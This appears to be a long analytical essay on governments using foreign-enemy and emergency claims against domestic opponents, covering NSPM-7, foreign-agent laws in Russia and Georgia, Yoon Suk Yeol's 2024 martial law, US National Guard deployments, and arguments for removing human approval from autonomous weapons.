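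The clause does not make clear whether the organizations and Americans must themselves have broken these laws, or only the foreign networks to which they have ties. The first reading is fairly narrow because the clause names specific offences. Under the second, investigators could pursue a charity because a foreign foundation that funds it has come under suspicion. Either way, the target can be several steps from any violence, such as a person who supports a group that encourages others to commit it. Trump also told the attorney general to include politically motivated trespass and civil disorder among the priorities, although the legal definition of domestic terrorism requires acts dangerous to human life.

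The law firm DLA Piper (2025) told clients that the memorandum creates no new legal authority but signals aggressive use of existing laws. Baker McKenzie's *Federal strategy targets domestic terrorism* (2025) warned that nonprofits with foreign donors or international partners could face scrutiny.

The Brennan Center's *Trump's Orders Targeting Antifascism Aim to Criminalize Opposition* (2025) finds no evidence that the people behind the incidents Trump listed acted together. It also notes that his list leaves out the Capitol attack, a white supremacist's mass shooting in Buffalo and the 2025 shootings of two Democratic legislators in Minnesota. Prosecutors charged one person for Kirk's murder, one for the healthcare executive's and one for the plot against the justice, and accused no foreign government of directing them. Critics also object that the memorandum treats "anti-capitalism" and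 hostility to traditional views on family and religion as common threads of the violence. Investigators who use opinions as a guide to violence will look at many people who have had no part in it, as the FBI did with King's adviser.

The administration has also been inconsistent about enforcing the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal charges under the act to conduct resembling traditional espionage. Seven months later the task forces were ordered to look for FARA violations among groups connected with protest. Most FARA violations involve neither violence nor spying, though the administration could argue that funding for violence deserves more attention than unregistered lobbying.

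On 4 December 2025 Bondi sent all federal prosecutors and law enforcement agencies instructions for carrying out NSPM-7, according to the Council on Foundations' *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence*. She told agencies to give the FBI their information on antifa, a loose movement of militant anti-fascists, and told the FBI to list groups that might be engaged in domestic terrorism. The Treasury said it would trace the money.

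The main prosecution concerned an attack that came before the memorandum. On 4 July 2025 a group set off fireworks outside an immigration detention centre in Alvarado, Texas, and one of them shot a police officer, who survived. Prosecutors called the group an antifa cell and charged members with giving material support to terrorists. Five people pleaded guilty in November, and a jury convicted others in March 2026. Some defendants said they had come only for a noisy protest. The charge did not require a link to a foreign organization, which suggests that the government could already prosecute such violence without tying it to a foreign enemy.

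### Antifa as a foreign threat

Trump had declared antifa a "domestic terrorist organization" three days before NSPM-7, but the label had no legal effect because no law lets a president give a domestic group that status. A 1996 law does let the secretary of state designate foreign terrorist organizations, and anyone who knowingly gives one money, training or other support risks 20 years in prison.

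In November 2025 the State Department designated four European groups: Antifa Ost in Germany, an Italian anarchist federation and two small Greek organizations. It accused them of beatings, bombings and letter bombs in Europe. The threats were real. Antifa Ost members had used hammers to attack people they took for neo-Nazis, and German courts had already convicted several of them. But the groups were not obviously a threat to Americans, and the department did not show that any of them gave orders to anyone in the United States.

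A month earlier, Just Security's *How Designating Antifa as a Foreign Terrorist Organization Could Threaten Civil Liberties* (2025) had warned that a designation would expose American activists to asset freezes, deportations and FISA surveillance. The actual designation was narrower because it named particular groups, and a protester in Portland who calls himself antifa is not thereby a member of Antifa Ost. FISA also has its own definition of a foreign terrorist group, and a judge still has to find that an American is an agent of one. The danger is that prosecutors and investigators could treat a shared name, a donation to a German defendant's legal fund or a visit to an activist abroad as proof of a connection to a designated group.

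In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld the ban on supporting designated foreign groups, even where the support was training in peaceful negotiation. But it treated independent advocacy as lawful, so an American may praise such a group as long as he does not coordinate with it or act under its direction. The Brennan Center stresses that the Court did not suggest Congress could extend the same ban to domestic organizations. This distinction gives the government a strong incentive to describe a domestic movement as part of a foreign one.

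### Foreign-agent laws in Russia and Georgia

Russia and Georgia put a similar idea into registration laws, and both governments cited the American act as their model.

| Law | Who must register | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1938 | People who do political or publicity work for a foreigner, at the foreigner's order, request, direction or control | Public reports on contracts and spending |
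| Russia, 2012 | Organizations that take foreign money and engage in loosely defined "political activity" | Labels on publications, audits, fines |
| Russia, 2022 | Anyone whom the state considers under foreign influence, with or without money | Also bans on teaching children and organizing public events |
| Georgia, 2024 | Groups and media with more than 20 per cent of their income from abroad | A register of those "pursuing the interests of a foreign power", fines |
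| Georgia, 2025 | A near copy of the American act | Up to five years in prison |

Under Russian law, being a foreign agent at first depended on receiving foreign money and later on being under foreign influence, which can include persuasion. By the later standard, a Russian who reads a foreign argument and agrees with it is hard to distinguish from an agent. In December 2021 the Supreme Court ordered Memorial, an organization that documented Soviet repression, to close. The legal ground was that Memorial had failed to label its material as a foreign agent's, but the prosecutor complained to the court that it had created a false image of the Soviet Union as a terrorist state.

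Georgia's ruling party, Georgian Dream, withdrew a bill on foreign-funded organizations in 2023 after large protests, then passed one in 2024 over the president's veto and despite larger protests. The party had a fair argument for disclosure, since Western donors paid for most of the country's independent groups, and the European Commission had itself proposed a register of lobbying for foreign governments. But few Georgian foundations could have replaced those donors, so the law's threshold of 20 per cent foreign funding covered nearly every organization that monitored elections or courts. The law labeled these organizations as serving foreign interests based only on where their money came from, whether or not donors directed their work.

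Georgia's 2025 law is harder to criticize because its wording is close to that of FARA, which does require a relationship with a foreign principal. The American act has also been misused. In 1951 the government prosecuted the 83-year-old scholar W. E. B. Du Bois, who had led a campaign against nuclear weapons, as an unregistered agent of a peace organization in Europe. Its evidence was largely that his group and the European one said the same things. The judge ended the trial before the jury could deliberate, because the prosecution had not proved that one acted for the other. That protection depended on a judge who was free to rule against the government, and Georgian defendants face courts that the ruling party has been accused of controlling. The Georgian government also requires its own approval for most foreign grants.

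### Telling direction from sympathy

Some claims of foreign direction are true. In March 2024 an Englishman, Dylan Earl, arranged an arson attack on a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. Police found messages in which he discussed targets and payment with the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization. In 2025 a judge sentenced him to 17 years in prison. A government that dismissed every such claim as a pretext would leave its citizens unprotected from attacks like this one.

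The CIA's report of June 1969 treated foreign encouragement, funding, training, and direction as separate questions and answered each one. These distinctions can serve as a general test, under which the state may do only what the proven relationship justifies.

| Relationship | Evidence that would show it | What it can justify |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | Shared slogans or aims | No action against the citizen |
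| Contact | Travel, meetings, messages | Inquiries about the foreigner |
| Funding or training | Bank records, courses, equipment | Disclosure, and an inquiry into what the giver asked for in return |
| Direction | Instructions, and acts that followed from them | Surveillance with a judge's approval, and prosecution for any crime |

Foreign money is the hardest evidence to interpret, because a grant may buy obedience or may go to people who already wanted to do the work. In 2024 a Florida jury convicted three members of the Uhuru Movement, a black nationalist organization, of conspiring to act as agents of Russia. A Russian with ties to the security service had paid for a protest tour. The jury acquitted them of acting as agents, and the judge gave them probation. The group had held much the same views since the 1970s, so the payments may have changed its activities without changing its beliefs.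 Evidence of what the group did because of the money is more useful than evidence that it took any.

It also matters whether protesters know about the foreign involvement. In May 2016 Russian operatives posing as Americans on Facebook announced two opposing rallies outside an Islamic centre in Houston, and real Texans came to both. The protesters were not Russian agents, because they did not know who had organized the rallies. The sensible response was to expose and block the operatives and leave the protesters alone. Similarly, proof that one organizer takes orders from abroad does not show that the thousands who march behind him do. The FBI had real evidence against the Communist Party, but it spent decades extending its suspicion to people who merely agreed with the party about segregation.

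Someone outside the investigating agency has to judge the evidence, and the agency needs to know in advance what finding would close the case. Johnson had an adequate answer in November 1967. A rule ending the inquiry after a negative finding, unless new evidence appeared, would have stopped CHAOS before it created most of its files. NSPM-7 requires regular progress reports to the president but sets no date or finding at which the investigations should stop.

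## Foreign-enemy claims as grounds for using troops at home

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in a televised speech. He said he was defending the country against North Korean communist forces and wiping out "anti-state forces" that supported them. South Korea does face a more serious foreign threat than most democracies do, since North Korea has nuclear weapons and the two countries have never signed a peace treaty. But Yoon spent most of the speech on the opposition, which held a majority in the National Assembly, had tried to impeach several of his officials and was cutting his budget.

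The first decree under martial law banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and put the news media under military control. It also ordered junior doctors, who had walked out in February over a plan to train more doctors, to return to work within 48 hours. The doctors had no link to North Korea, which suggests that the claimed North Korean threat was a pretext.

### Six hours in Seoul

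South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law in war or a comparable emergency, but he must lift it if a majority of all members of the National Assembly ask him to. Lawmakers therefore had to reach their chamber and vote before soldiers cleared it. Police closed the gates, and special forces landed by helicopter and broke windows to get in. Members, including the 67-year-old Speaker, climbed the fence while staff held off the soldiers with furniture and fire extinguishers. At about 1 a.m., some two and a half hours after the declaration, all 190 members present, 18 of them from Yoon's own party, voted to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it at about 4:30 a.m.

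The vote succeeded partly because some officers were slow to obey. A colonel in the capital's defence command held up the helicopters by delaying their permission to enter restricted airspace. Kwak Jong-geun, who led the special forces, later testified that Yoon had told him by telephone to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out. Kwak did not pass on the order. Another commander, Cho Sung-hyun, testified that he received a similar order and told reinforcements not to cross a bridge leading to the Assembly. The deputy head of the intelligence service refused to help track down politicians on an arrest list.

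Yoon has consistently said he meant to warn the public that the opposition was paralysing the state, and that he sent only a small force to keep order. He argued that if he had wanted to stop the Assembly from working, he would have acted at a weekend and cut off its power and water. He also told the Constitutional Court that nothing had happened, and that the case was like chasing the moon's reflection in a lake. His former defence minister testified that the order was to pull out "agents", which meant the soldiers but sounds like "lawmakers" in Korean.

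Yoon said he had also sent soldiers to the national election commission because North Korea had tried to hack it and inspectors had found its computers badly protected. The weaknesses were real, but they did not show that anyone had changed a vote, and the remedy was better security.

In April 2025 the Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office. The judges agreed that the Assembly should have tried harder to compromise with him, but found that a political deadlock was not an emergency that required soldiers. They credited the Assembly's quick vote to end martial law to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. So if nothing happened, as Yoon claimed, it was because other people prevented it.

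### The drones over Pyongyang

In October 2024, South Korean drones flew over Pyongyang, North Korea's capital. Prosecutors accused Yoon of trying to provoke the North into a military response that would give him a reason to declare martial law, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). One drone crashed, which gave away military secrets. North Korea protested but did not attack, and Yoon declared martial law anyway.

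On 4 December 2026, an appeals court found that Yoon had approved the flights to create the conditions for martial law, believing that he could use his authority over the armed forces "for political gains" (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026). The North had been sending balloons full of rubbish across the border since May, which was a possible military reason for the flights, but the courts did not accept that this was why Yoon approved them. The appeals court cut his sentence from 30 years to 23 and held that the crime of benefiting the enemy requires actual damage to the country's military interests, a narrower reading than the lower court's.

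Provoking an enemy goes further than the pretexts that Madison and the Virginia Assembly worried about, because it creates a real danger. The government does not have to wait for a threat or invent one that could be exposed, and citizens who rally against the enemy may never learn who started the conflict. South Koreans found out because the plan failed and the next government allowed an independent prosecutor to question the officers involved.

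Yoon faces several other sentences. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection, and he appealed. In July the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year term, which is final. According to ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026), his offences in that case were denying cabinet members their right to deliberate on martial law, falsifying the proclamation to hide this, and using his security service to resist arrest. The guards had turned investigators away on 3 January 2025, but twelve days later most of them stood aside.

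### An invasion without an army

American presidents can act against the citizens of an enemy country under the Alien Enemies Act, the only one of the 1798 laws against foreigners and critics still in force. It applies in a declared war, or when a foreign nation or government carries out or threatens an "invasion or predatory incursion". Until 2025, presidents had used it only in the War of 1812 and the two world wars.

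In March 2025 President Donald Trump proclaimed that Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan criminal gang, was invading the United States at the direction of Venezuela's government. The gang had committed serious crimes, but his legal argument depended on a link to a state. In April the National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for the American intelligence agencies, concluded that Venezuela's government probably was not directing the gang's operations in the United States. FBI analysts thought that some Venezuelan officials were helping the gang's members migrate. The director of national intelligence dismissed the council's two leaders in May, and her office accused them of politicizing intelligence.

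The government flew 137 men to a prison in El Salvador under the Alien Enemies Act on the day it published the proclamation invoking it. A judge ordered planes already in the air to turn back, but they did not. Government lawyers argued that only the president could decide whether an invasion was under way. In April 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that detainees must have notice and a chance to challenge their removal, in the district where the government was holding them. It did not decide whether there had been an invasion, and lower courts disagreed. A Texas judge held that the act required an organized armed attack, while a Pennsylvania judge thought a gang could make a "predatory incursion". An appeals panel ruled against the government in September, but the full court set that ruling aside to hear the case again.

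Trump soon applied the same language to protests by Americans. In June 2025 he told soldiers at Fort Bragg that rioters in Los Angeles carrying foreign flags were continuing a "foreign invasion". In September he told the country's senior officers that the United States faced an invasion "from within", no different from a foreign enemy but harder to fight because these enemies wore no uniforms. Argentina's generals had described their enemy in much the same way. In the United States, however, laws still limited what soldiers could do at home, and courts could hear complaints.

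### The National Guard and *Trump v. Illinois*

Each state's National Guard is a part-time force that normally answers to the governor, but the president can take command of it in some circumstances. In June 2025, after protests against immigration arrests, Trump sent about 4,000 members of California's Guard and 700 Marines to Los Angeles. The governor did not want them, and the police chief said they made his job harder, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Trump later sent or tried to send troops to other cities, including Portland and Chicago.

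For these three cities he used a law that lets the president call up the Guard when a foreign nation invades or threatens to, when there is a rebellion or a danger of one, or when he is "unable with the regular forces" to carry out federal law. Despite the talk of invasion, the government relied in court on rebellion and on the inability to enforce the law, citing attacks on immigration officers and buildings. Some of the attacks were real, but in October 2025 a judge Trump had appointed found that the president's account of Portland was "untethered to the facts".

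The decisive ruling came in a case about Chicago. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, Trump called up 300 members of the Illinois Guard on 4 October 2025, and troops from Texas followed the next day. A judge blocked the deployment on 9 October. The government argued that "regular forces" meant civilian officers, such as immigration agents, who could not cope alone. On 23 December the justices voted 6 to 3 against letting the deployment go ahead. Their unsigned ruling held that "regular forces" probably means the regular military, according to Bloomberg Government's *Conservative Justices Split on Denying Trump Guard Deployment* (2025).

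The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 forbids the use of the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. If the president may call up the Guard only when the army cannot enforce the law, the army must already be allowed to enforce it. The government had named no law that allowed the army to do so in Illinois.

The administration also claimed a "protective power", an inherent authority to defend federal staff and property with troops. It argued that guarding immigration agents is not enforcing the law, so the 1878 act does not apply. The Court answered that if guarding is not law enforcement, the president cannot justify it with a statute that applies when he is unable to enforce the law. The Court did not decide whether the protective power exists. Its order was preliminary, and Justices Samuel Alito, Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch dissented. American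 Oversight, a watchdog group, records that the administration withdrew its remaining federalized troops from Los Angeles, Chicago and Portland in January 2026. Guard members stayed in Washington and Memphis under other arrangements.

The ruling left open the Insurrection Act, an exception to the 1878 law that Trump has often threatened to use. It lets a president send soldiers when a state asks for help against an insurrection, when he judges that obstruction or rebellion makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts, or when violence deprives people of constitutional rights that the state will not protect. The last ground also covers conspiracies that obstruct federal law. None of these grounds requires a foreign enemy. President Eisenhower used the act in 1957 to protect nine Black students at a school in Little Rock. President Grover Cleveland used it in 1894 against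 a railway strike in which about 30 people died. The general in charge declared that anyone who disobeyed was "a public enemy, and as such is to be destroyed".

Lawyers disagree about how far judges can review a president's decision to use troops at home. *Why the Insurrection Act's Broadest Trigger Should Be Read Narrowly*, by Braver and Desai (2026), finds substantial limits on that trigger in the drafting history. In earlier work summarized by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), Braver argues that judges owe the president little deference except on the ground that expressly depends on what he "considers". Appeals courts did defer in the Guard cases, and one asked only whether the president had made a plausible assessment "within a range of honest judgment". Orpett, Roberts and Voss (2026), in *The Military and Elections, Part II*, conclude that a president might be able to keep troops in the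 streets for months without a sound legal theory while the courts work through the case.

### Armed enemies at the polls

Before the congressional elections of November 2026, many Democrats feared that Trump would use soldiers or emergency powers to interfere with the vote. A federal law makes it a crime for anyone in the government's civil or military service to bring "troops or armed men" to a polling place, unless they are needed to "repel armed enemies of the United States". An offender faces up to five years in prison and can never again hold federal office.

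Congress first barred troops from polling places in 1865, after Union troops had interfered with elections in several border states. The law made exceptions for repelling armed enemies and for keeping "the peace at the polls", but Congress removed the second exception in 1909. A Senate committee had defended the interference, arguing that the country was at war and should keep its enemies from voting or running for office. Congress rejected that view, according to *The Military and Elections, Part I* (Orpett, Roberts and Voss, 2026). The armed enemies of 1865 were American rebels, so the remaining exception is not limited to foreigners, but it does require an enemy with weapons. *Presidents Cannot Distort Laws To Justify Deploying Federal Forces* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that a foreign cyberattack would not qualify.

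The government has read the law differently in the past. In 1968 Justice Department lawyers wrote, in a page-and-a-half opinion with little legal analysis, that the ban did not limit the president's power under the Insurrection Act. A president could also claim a constitutional power to defend an election office against a foreign attack. No court has ruled on either argument. The ban is also weak in practice, because the president's own Justice Department would have to prosecute offenders, and the president could pardon them.

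Trump had considered making such a claim before. After he lost the 2020 election, advisers urged him to declare an emergency over supposed foreign interference and have the military seize voting machines. American intelligence agencies found no sign that any foreign government had tried to alter the voting itself. In 2026 he said he regretted not sending the Guard to seize the machines.

In July 2026 Trump claimed in a televised address that elections were open to foreign manipulation, and repeated the falsehood that he had won in 2020. Chidi reports in the Guardian article *Trump laying groundwork to impose national emergency by sowing election distrust* (2026) that Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon predicted a national emergency by the end of August. Asked whether he would declare one, Trump replied that "stranger things have happened". He had already declared an emergency over foreign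 election interference in 2018, but it only authorizes sanctions. Morales-Doyle of the Brennan Center argues in *Trump Can't Use Emergency Powers to Interfere with Elections* (2026) that no emergency law lets a president seize voting machines or send troops to the polls.

The administration neither sent the troops nor declared the new emergency. On the morning of the vote, *Election Day arrives after a surge in early voting* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, reported that none of the steps Democrats most feared had happened and that courts had blocked most of the administration's legal efforts. The night before, the Supreme Court had refused to make California set aside thousands of ballots in a search for noncitizen voters. *Tens of millions cast ballots for midterms despite worries of Trump's interference* (Wang and Parks, National Public Radio, 2026) found no major disruption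 by the administration.

The Justice Department sent about 1,000 monitors, and officials in Michigan complained that some of them exceeded their authority in Dearborn and Flint. But Huseman (2026), in *Election officials prepared for the worst. Trump's midterm threats never fully materialized*, reported that no major national or statewide Republican had disputed the results by the end of the night, and that election officials did not know whether their preparations had deterred anything. Earlier in the year, Trump had declined to rule out sending the Guard or federal officers to polling places, according to News From The States' *Election experts see few legal options for Trump to meddle* (2026). By election day, his administration was insisting that no armed federal officers would guard polling places. Republicans lost by margins too large to challenge easily, so the quiet vote is weak evidence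 about the strength of the law.

### Which checks held, and how fast

| Check | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Voted down martial law in about two and a half hours | Passed no limit on the deployments |
| Lower courts | Convicted Yoon of insurrection after 14 months | Blocked the Chicago deployment in five days |
| Highest court | Removed Yoon after four months | Ruled on Chicago after eleven weeks |
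| Officers and soldiers | Slowed or ignored orders the same night | Received no comparable order |

South Korea's Assembly could end martial law because the constitution lets a simple majority do so without a presidential veto, and the opposition had that majority. In the United States, Congress usually needs two-thirds of both houses to end an emergency against a president's wishes, and Trump's party controlled both houses. In June 2026, Republicans on the Senate Armed Services Committee blocked an amendment that would have barred spending federal money to send troops to seize ballots or voting machines.

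American courts were therefore the main check on the government. A judge can stop a deployment within days, but only if someone sues and the government obeys. The planes to El Salvador show what can happen when the government doesn't obey. Courts also could not have acted in time to help South Korea's lawmakers. In Los Angeles, a judge ruled against the deployment within a week, but an appeals court let the troops stay while the case continued.

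Unlike a court order, the Assembly's vote depended on soldiers letting its members meet. In May 1980, when General Chun Doo-hwan extended martial law, troops occupied the Assembly and prevented its members from voting. Paratroopers then killed well over a hundred people in the city of Gwangju. South Korean courts convicted Chun in 1996, so the officers of 2024 knew that obeying orders like his could end in prison. If they had moved an hour faster, they might have prevented the vote and made the constitutional rule useless.

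In August 2026 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Dan Caine, wrote to Senator Elissa Slotkin that the military had no plans to send troops to polling places or seize ballots. He added that he had "neither received nor anticipate receiving any unlawful order" about the elections, according to AsiaOne's *US military has no plans to send troops to the polls* (2026). This public commitment would have made a later order to do either more awkward to give, but it could not bind the president.

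Officers who question domestic orders can face consequences. In November 2025, Slotkin and five other Democrats in Congress released a video telling service members they could refuse illegal orders. Trump called it seditious, and prosecutors sought charges, but a grand jury refused to indict them. In Los Angeles that summer, Major General Scott Sherman had objected to a plan to send troops into a crowded park alongside immigration agents. He later testified that a Border Patrol commander questioned his loyalty to the country. The operation went ahead about three weeks later, on a quieter day, and most of the soldiers stayed in their vehicles.

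## The argument that machine-speed enemies leave no time for human approval

South Korea's lawmakers had about two and a half hours to stop Yoon's martial law. Many defence officials expect a future attack to leave them only seconds to respond. They say a machine-speed adversary will use software to find a target, choose a weapon and strike almost at once, and that each approval the defender needs will add delay. They conclude that a government must either authorize someone to fire before the attack comes or let a machine decide when it does. The argument resembles Hamilton's case for "dispatch", but it assumes much less time to act.

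Frank Kendall, who ran the US Air Force until January 2025, said that a force that needs a person to approve each attack would lose to one that doesn't. In March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave the example of a Chinese hypersonic missile that would leave the United States 90 seconds to respond. He was explaining his dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that some senior leaders make a more cautious argument, that the United States may have to build such weapons if its competitors do.

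Admiral Brad Cooper, who led American forces in the war with Iran that month, said AI now took seconds to do work that used to take hours or days, and that people would still make the final decision to shoot. On his account, faster staff work leaves a commander more time to decide.

### Approval to buy and approval to fire

Officials often use "speed" to mean how fast the Pentagon adopts AI rather than how fast an enemy can attack. Michael did so in January 2026 when he said, "Speed defines victory in the AI era," according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had just issued an AI strategy that set "aggressive timelines" and promised to remove bureaucratic barriers, as Defense Daily's *Hegseth Directs ‘AI-First’ Military Strategy* reported. In that strategy the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon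 is now also called, accepted that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its makers intend.

The Pentagon's counter-drone task force makes a similar case. A spokesperson said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Hegseth's later guidance concerns approvals for buying and fielding weapons that can destroy drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

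Complaints about slow military purchasing may be fair, since soldiers can die while an office takes two years to buy a jammer. But slow purchasing is not evidence that a crew under attack lacks time to ask permission. Nor does the speed of an incoming drone justify skipping a weapon's tests, because they take place months before anyone fires it.

### A time budget

People have time to approve a shot only if they can do so within the warning time, which is the distance at which the defender detects the weapon divided by the weapon's speed. A drone flying at 40 metres a second and detected 2 kilometres away leaves 50 seconds. Suppose three people must approve the shot and each takes 20 seconds. If they decide one after another, they need 60 seconds and the drone arrives first. If they decide at the same time, they need about 20 seconds.

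All the figures in this table are illustrative.

| Incoming weapon | Warning time | Approvals in sequence (60 seconds) | Approvals in parallel (about 20 seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone at 40 metres a second, seen at 2 kilometres | 50 seconds | 10 seconds too slow | 30 seconds to spare |
| Same drone, seen at 3 kilometres | 75 seconds | 15 seconds to spare | 55 seconds to spare |
| Same drone, seen at 600 metres | 15 seconds | 45 seconds too slow | 5 seconds too slow |
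| Missile at 300 metres a second, seen at 3 kilometres | 10 seconds | 50 seconds too slow | 10 seconds too slow |

The argument for removing human approval holds only when the warning time is shorter than the fastest approval the defender could arrange. It holds for the missile and for the drone that appears at 600 metres, but not for the drone at 2 kilometres, where the defender can change the procedure or put a sensor 400 metres further out. The defender also needs time to shoot. If that takes 10 seconds, even parallel approval requires 30 seconds of warning, so this drone would have to be detected at least 1,200 metres away.

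Parallel approval has limits. A lawyer cannot judge a target that nobody has identified yet, and three people looking at the same faulty screen may make the same mistake. If 30 drones arrive together and one officer spends 20 seconds on each, the last decision comes after ten minutes, so the officer would have to approve firing on the whole group. That is still a human decision, but a less careful one.

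Another option is for a person to supervise a machine that fires unless told to stop. This saves time because the supervisor acts only to object. But a distracted or confused supervisor in effect approves the firing, much as an American national emergency continues when Congress does nothing.

Human approval can also add very little. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. The crew that hit the British jet had less than a minute to decide and trusted the system's report that an enemy missile was coming. The case supports the argument that people cannot add much in so short a time, but it also shows that fast mistakes can be deadly.

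Jamming can also prevent human approval, even when there is time for it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the V2U, a Russian drone that can reportedly select and attack targets by itself where radio control is impossible. Because no approval can reach the drone there, a person has to decide before launch, and that approval can go out of date. In Just Security's example, a commander sends a swarm against a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time it arrives. It is unclear whether the approval still covers a single tank hiding nearby.

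### American policy

American rules already allow for attacks that come with little warning. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats have described this standard as deliberately flexible, and the right level depends partly on the time available to engage. The directive lets senior officials approve autonomous weapons after reviews before development and before fielding. It exempts from these reviews supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks by hitting objects rather than people. The Navy has used a gun of this kind, the Phalanx, since 1980.

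A Pentagon official told NOTUS in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the autonomous weapons directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this, though it may be what the military does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted before the 2023 revision that the phrase had never appeared in Pentagon policy. The Pentagon can also waive the directive's reviews "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

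On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered another revision within 90 days in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He complained that earlier administrations had slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors used autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. But he did not claim that people lack time to decide. The memorandum requires AI that people can monitor and correct, and it keeps commanders responsible.

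Critics feared that the revision would weaken human judgment. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) had already warned that January's AI strategy "apparently removed" the requirement. That seems too strong, since five months later Trump treated the directive as still in force. In a letter dated a week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, asked Hegseth about any change that would shorten testing or limit operators' judgment (Gallego 2026). Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, worried less because he expected the military to insist on reliable weapons, but he still wanted Congress to put human control over the use of force into law.

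On 10 June, a US Senate committee approved a defence bill that stresses human judgment and responsibility but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). A related bill, published by the Office of Senator Coons (2026), would require that people be able to shut down systems that behave unlawfully or in unintended ways. The committee did not specify how much human judgment is enough, so a commander could still argue that a short warning justifies very little of it.

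Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. It would lead the military's use of drones and robots and become its twelfth combatant command, according to Weeks (2026), *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. A 30 November memo, obtained by Vincent (2026) for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, sets 1 October 2027 as the target date for the command to begin operating. Its mission statement is about building and sustaining large numbers of cheap unmanned systems, and does not specify who would approve an attack.

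The new command needs authority from Congress. According to the memo, if Congress does not pass the legislation, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". He can delegate only powers he already has, so this may be ordinary planning. But the Pentagon chose the deadline, which is ten months away, so the speed of enemy drones is no reason to go ahead without a vote.

International rules are further off. On 21 November 2026, states meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave themselves two years to draft rules on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether the rules would be binding. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross had wanted binding rules within a year, while the United States had proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal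 rules on AI weapons*, describes how a proposal to "negotiate" became, after Russia objected, a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", a process in which every state has a veto.

### The race with China

Proponents of a wider version of the argument say the United States cannot leave AI development to competing companies and slow legislation, because China might build a decisive system first. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the government would have to take charge of the most advanced work. That November a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Trump compared the urgency of his Genesis Mission, a 2025 plan to pool federal data and computing for AI research, to that of the Manhattan Project.

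Centralization could improve security, as its proponents claim. Companies competing to release products may protect their most dangerous systems badly, and a government can guard a few sites more easily than many. But Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an American crash programme would alarm China and invite sabotage. If they are right, centralization could increase the danger it is meant to reduce.

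NSPM-11 limits AI companies' power over the government without nationalizing them. Agencies must make sure no supplier can switch off an AI system the military depends on, or significantly change it without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. An army has good reason not to depend on a supplier's permission during a war, but the same terms make it harder for a company to enforce limits on how the military uses its product.

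An arms race lasts for years, so legislators have time to debate it. Having only seconds to respond to an incoming missile does not justify leaving them out of decisions about the race.

### Eisenhower's delegated nuclear authority

The United States has given commanders advance authority to use much more destructive weapons. In 1956 and 1957 President Eisenhower authorized certain military commanders to use nuclear weapons without asking him if an attack left no time to reach him, and commanders received detailed instructions in 1959. A Soviet strike could have killed him or cut his communications before he gave an order, and the threat of retaliation would not have deterred the Soviets if they could prevent it by killing him.

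According to the declassified documents, the authority covered foreign attacks on the United States, its territories and its forces abroad, and it went to senior commanders of forces meant to fight foreign enemies. Nothing in the documents suggests that it became a power over American citizens. The weapon was probably the strongest safeguard, since nobody can use a nuclear bomb to arrest a striker or break up a march. Eisenhower also worried that an officer down the chain of command might do something foolish, which gave him a reason to keep the authority narrow.

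Later presidents reduced the risk further. In 1962, Kennedy's administration began fitting code-operated locks to nuclear weapons in Europe, and in 1968 Lyndon Johnson tightened the instructions.

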